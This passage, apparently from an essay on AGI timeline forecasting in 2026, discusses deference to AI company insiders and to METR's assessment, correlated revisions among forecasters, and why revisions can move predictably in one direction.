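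Deference to insiders is harder to detect, because people seldom list it among their reasons. The AI Futures Project did list it in April 2026, writing that some company researchers it respects kept saying automated AI research would come sooner than the project itself expected. It put little weight on this, since many other researchers have later dates, but wrote that "it does count for something". It argued that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder (AC) by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must be at least slight evidence in favor.

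The argument is valid, and a made-up example shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose there is a 99% chance that some insiders would predict an early AC if it is coming by 2029, and a 90% chance that some would if it isn't, because AI companies attract optimists. A forecaster who starts at 50% should rise only to 52% on hearing the prediction. If no insider predicted an early AC, the same forecaster should drop to 9%.

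The events of autumn 2026 suggest that outside forecasters had been giving company statements little weight. When Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, the AI Futures Project barely changed its dates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that in September Amodei named AI that builds the next generation of AI as his first concern and asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI reported the same month that the tenth of its researchers who used AI agents most had increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Forecasters made their big revisions only after METR published its assessment on 5 November.

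Mowshowitz asked whether people had needed "three people from METR" to believe what the companies were saying, and what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. On the first question, it is reasonable to discount a claim from an interested party until somebody else has checked it, and METR wasn't selling shares. The second question is harder to answer, because a forecaster who thought in September that METR would probably confirm the companies' account should have made most of the revision then, and only the remainder in November.

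Very few outsiders have seen the internal evidence. Because of Anthropic's redactions, even Cotra had to rely on the METR team's judgement that AI is the main cause of the continuing acceleration. Forecasters who moved in November therefore still deferred on that point, but to METR rather than Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has different incentives and examined the records, but a great deal still depends on a small team's judgement of one company's data.

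In practice, forecasters combine all three. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites METR's assessment, the two September reports from the companies and AI's public record in mathematics. The link from mathematics to AI research is Patel's own argument. A machine that solves well-defined problems gives mathematicians only part of what they need, because they mainly want to understand things, whereas AI companies mainly want training recipes that work and don't much care why. Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good reply for research on well-defined problems, and readers can assess it without trusting any company.

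Kokotajlo's August estimate of coding uplift drew on the METR study, the survey of Anthropic's staff and, according to Lifland and colleagues, a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Nobody could say exactly how much of the resulting date comes from deference. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that public evidence accounted for most of the change until the autumn of 2026, and METR's assessment for most of it in November.

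### Influence on the companies

Outsiders have also influenced the companies, though more through their measurements than their forecasts. Anthropic tracks its progress on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which an outside research group designed. The doubling that impressed outsiders in November was therefore measured partly with an outside group's method.

After reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the more cautious "less than two". In the week that METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet its threshold for a doubling. Anthropic must have read the assessment beforehand, because it chose the redactions. METR's estimate may have influenced what Anthropic told investors, or Anthropic may have relied on newer figures of its own.

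OpenAI even recruited a forecaster, Kokotajlo, to its policy team in 2022, a year after he wrote a year-by-year prediction called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that the company had noticed how good the prediction was. He was limited in what he could publish about the future while he worked there, so for a while there was one fewer well-known independent forecaster.

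None of this shows an executive adopting an outsider's AGI date. Amodei attributes his date to scaling trends and Anthropic's revenue, and Legg settled on 2028 long before most of these forecasters had published anything. Hassabis is the most likely to have followed outsiders, since he moved his date earlier in the same period as many of them. But he also had access to Google's unreleased models, which would be enough reason to change his date.

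### Ten forecasters and one report

If ten forecasters move their dates after reading the same report, their moves are much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations of it. Suppose a reader gives AGI by some year a 20% chance, then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by then. The odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, and the probability rises to 50%. The reader then learns that a respected forecaster has moved because of the same report, counts this as new evidence of equal strength and rises to 80%. Counting a second such forecaster the same way takes the reader to 94%, even though the evidence hasn't changed since the reader first saw the report.

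Statisticians have a formula for how much a crowd loses in this way. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten people with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. With no correlation, they are worth ten.

The November revisions were closely connected. Cotra published on 6 November, with modelling help from Greenblatt and comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Four days later Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own revision, based largely on the same report, and Metaculus users cited it in turn. Patel cited METR on 13 November and thanked Thomas Larsen, another forecaster on FutureSearch's chart, for working on much of the essay. Each added something that deserves separate weight, such as a model or an argument about mathematics, but METR's estimate of a doubling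 should count only once.

Someone who has spent an hour on AGI dates will usually get a better forecast by deferring to someone who has spent years on them. But this misleads readers, who see two forecasts and assume that each came from a separate investigation. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people explain how they are deferring, for example by saying that they put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, or that they simply defer to Cotra.

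Another remedy is for forecasters to publish their estimates before adjusting them for other people's views. One forecaster explains in *Broad Timelines* that they usually state probabilities closer to their own view "to avoid deference cascades". When they take other people's opinions into account, their distribution gets a bit wider and their median later. They admit that their own view is hard to separate from the adjusted one, since it comes from talking to many people.

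That example also shows that deference doesn't always lead forecasters to earlier dates. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, so a lone superforecaster who suspected that AGI would come by 2035 had little to gain from saying so.

### Predictable revisions

FutureSearch says good forecasters can't predict the direction of their next revision, which is nearly right. More exactly, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If that average were higher, they would already have reason to raise today's probability.

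Mara, the hypothetical forecaster from the start, gives AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2032 and a 10% chance by the end of 2028. If AGI has arrived by the end of 2028, her 25% becomes 100%. If it hasn't, and she learns nothing else, the figure falls to 15/90, or about 17%. The average is

0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 16.7% = 25%.

Mara is 90% sure her probability will fall, and this isn't a mistake, because the unlikely rise would be much larger than the likely fall. The rule about direction works best for ordinary news, when a surprise in either direction would move the forecast by about the same amount.

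Median dates need more careful interpretation because they drift later in uneventful years, as Mara's would. Repeated moves to earlier dates therefore need more explanation than repeated moves to later ones.

Lifland moved his AGI median earlier four times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, then later twice, then earlier again in 2026. If the direction of each move were a coin toss, four in a row would go the same way one time in eight, so his record alone is weak evidence of a bias. Everyone on FutureSearch's chart who revised in early 2026 moved earlier, which would be stronger evidence if they had not all seen the same new models and talked to each other.

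A run of revisions in one direction can mean that a forecaster reacts too little to each piece of news. Someone at 2046 who has good evidence for 2030 but moves only halfway each time will go to 2038, then 2034, then 2032, and anyone watching could predict the next step. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions were late corrections of this kind. He also worries that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Forecasters who suspect they have overreacted, and expect to push their dates back once the excitement fades, should move part of the way now.

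Honest uncertainty can produce the same pattern. Cotra's January forecast was a compromise between the slow and fast time-horizon trends. If the fast trend is real, a forecaster who compromises this way will move earlier with each new model until no doubt remains, whereas if the slow trend had held, the same forecaster would have moved later several times in a row. We can't tell this apart from underreaction by looking at one series of revisions. Many series on unrelated questions could show the difference, but most AGI forecasters rely on the same few trends.

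Researchers' dates have sometimes moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, not significantly different from the 2016 result. The survey also included people who had answered in 2016, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Their expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57 in three years. If their dates could move that much later before 2020, they could presumably move as much earlier after ChatGPT, without the researchers having held a firm view at either time.

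FutureSearch labels the later swings by the companies that were in the news, saying forecasters moved their dates earlier in the ChatGPT era, later in the era of xAI, Meta and Gemini, and earlier again in the Anthropic era. If that is right, forecasters have been treating the most prominent company as a guide to the whole field. FutureSearch's own forecaster ended the April 2026 post by saying they felt they knew which way the next revision would go, which was a reason to make it that day.
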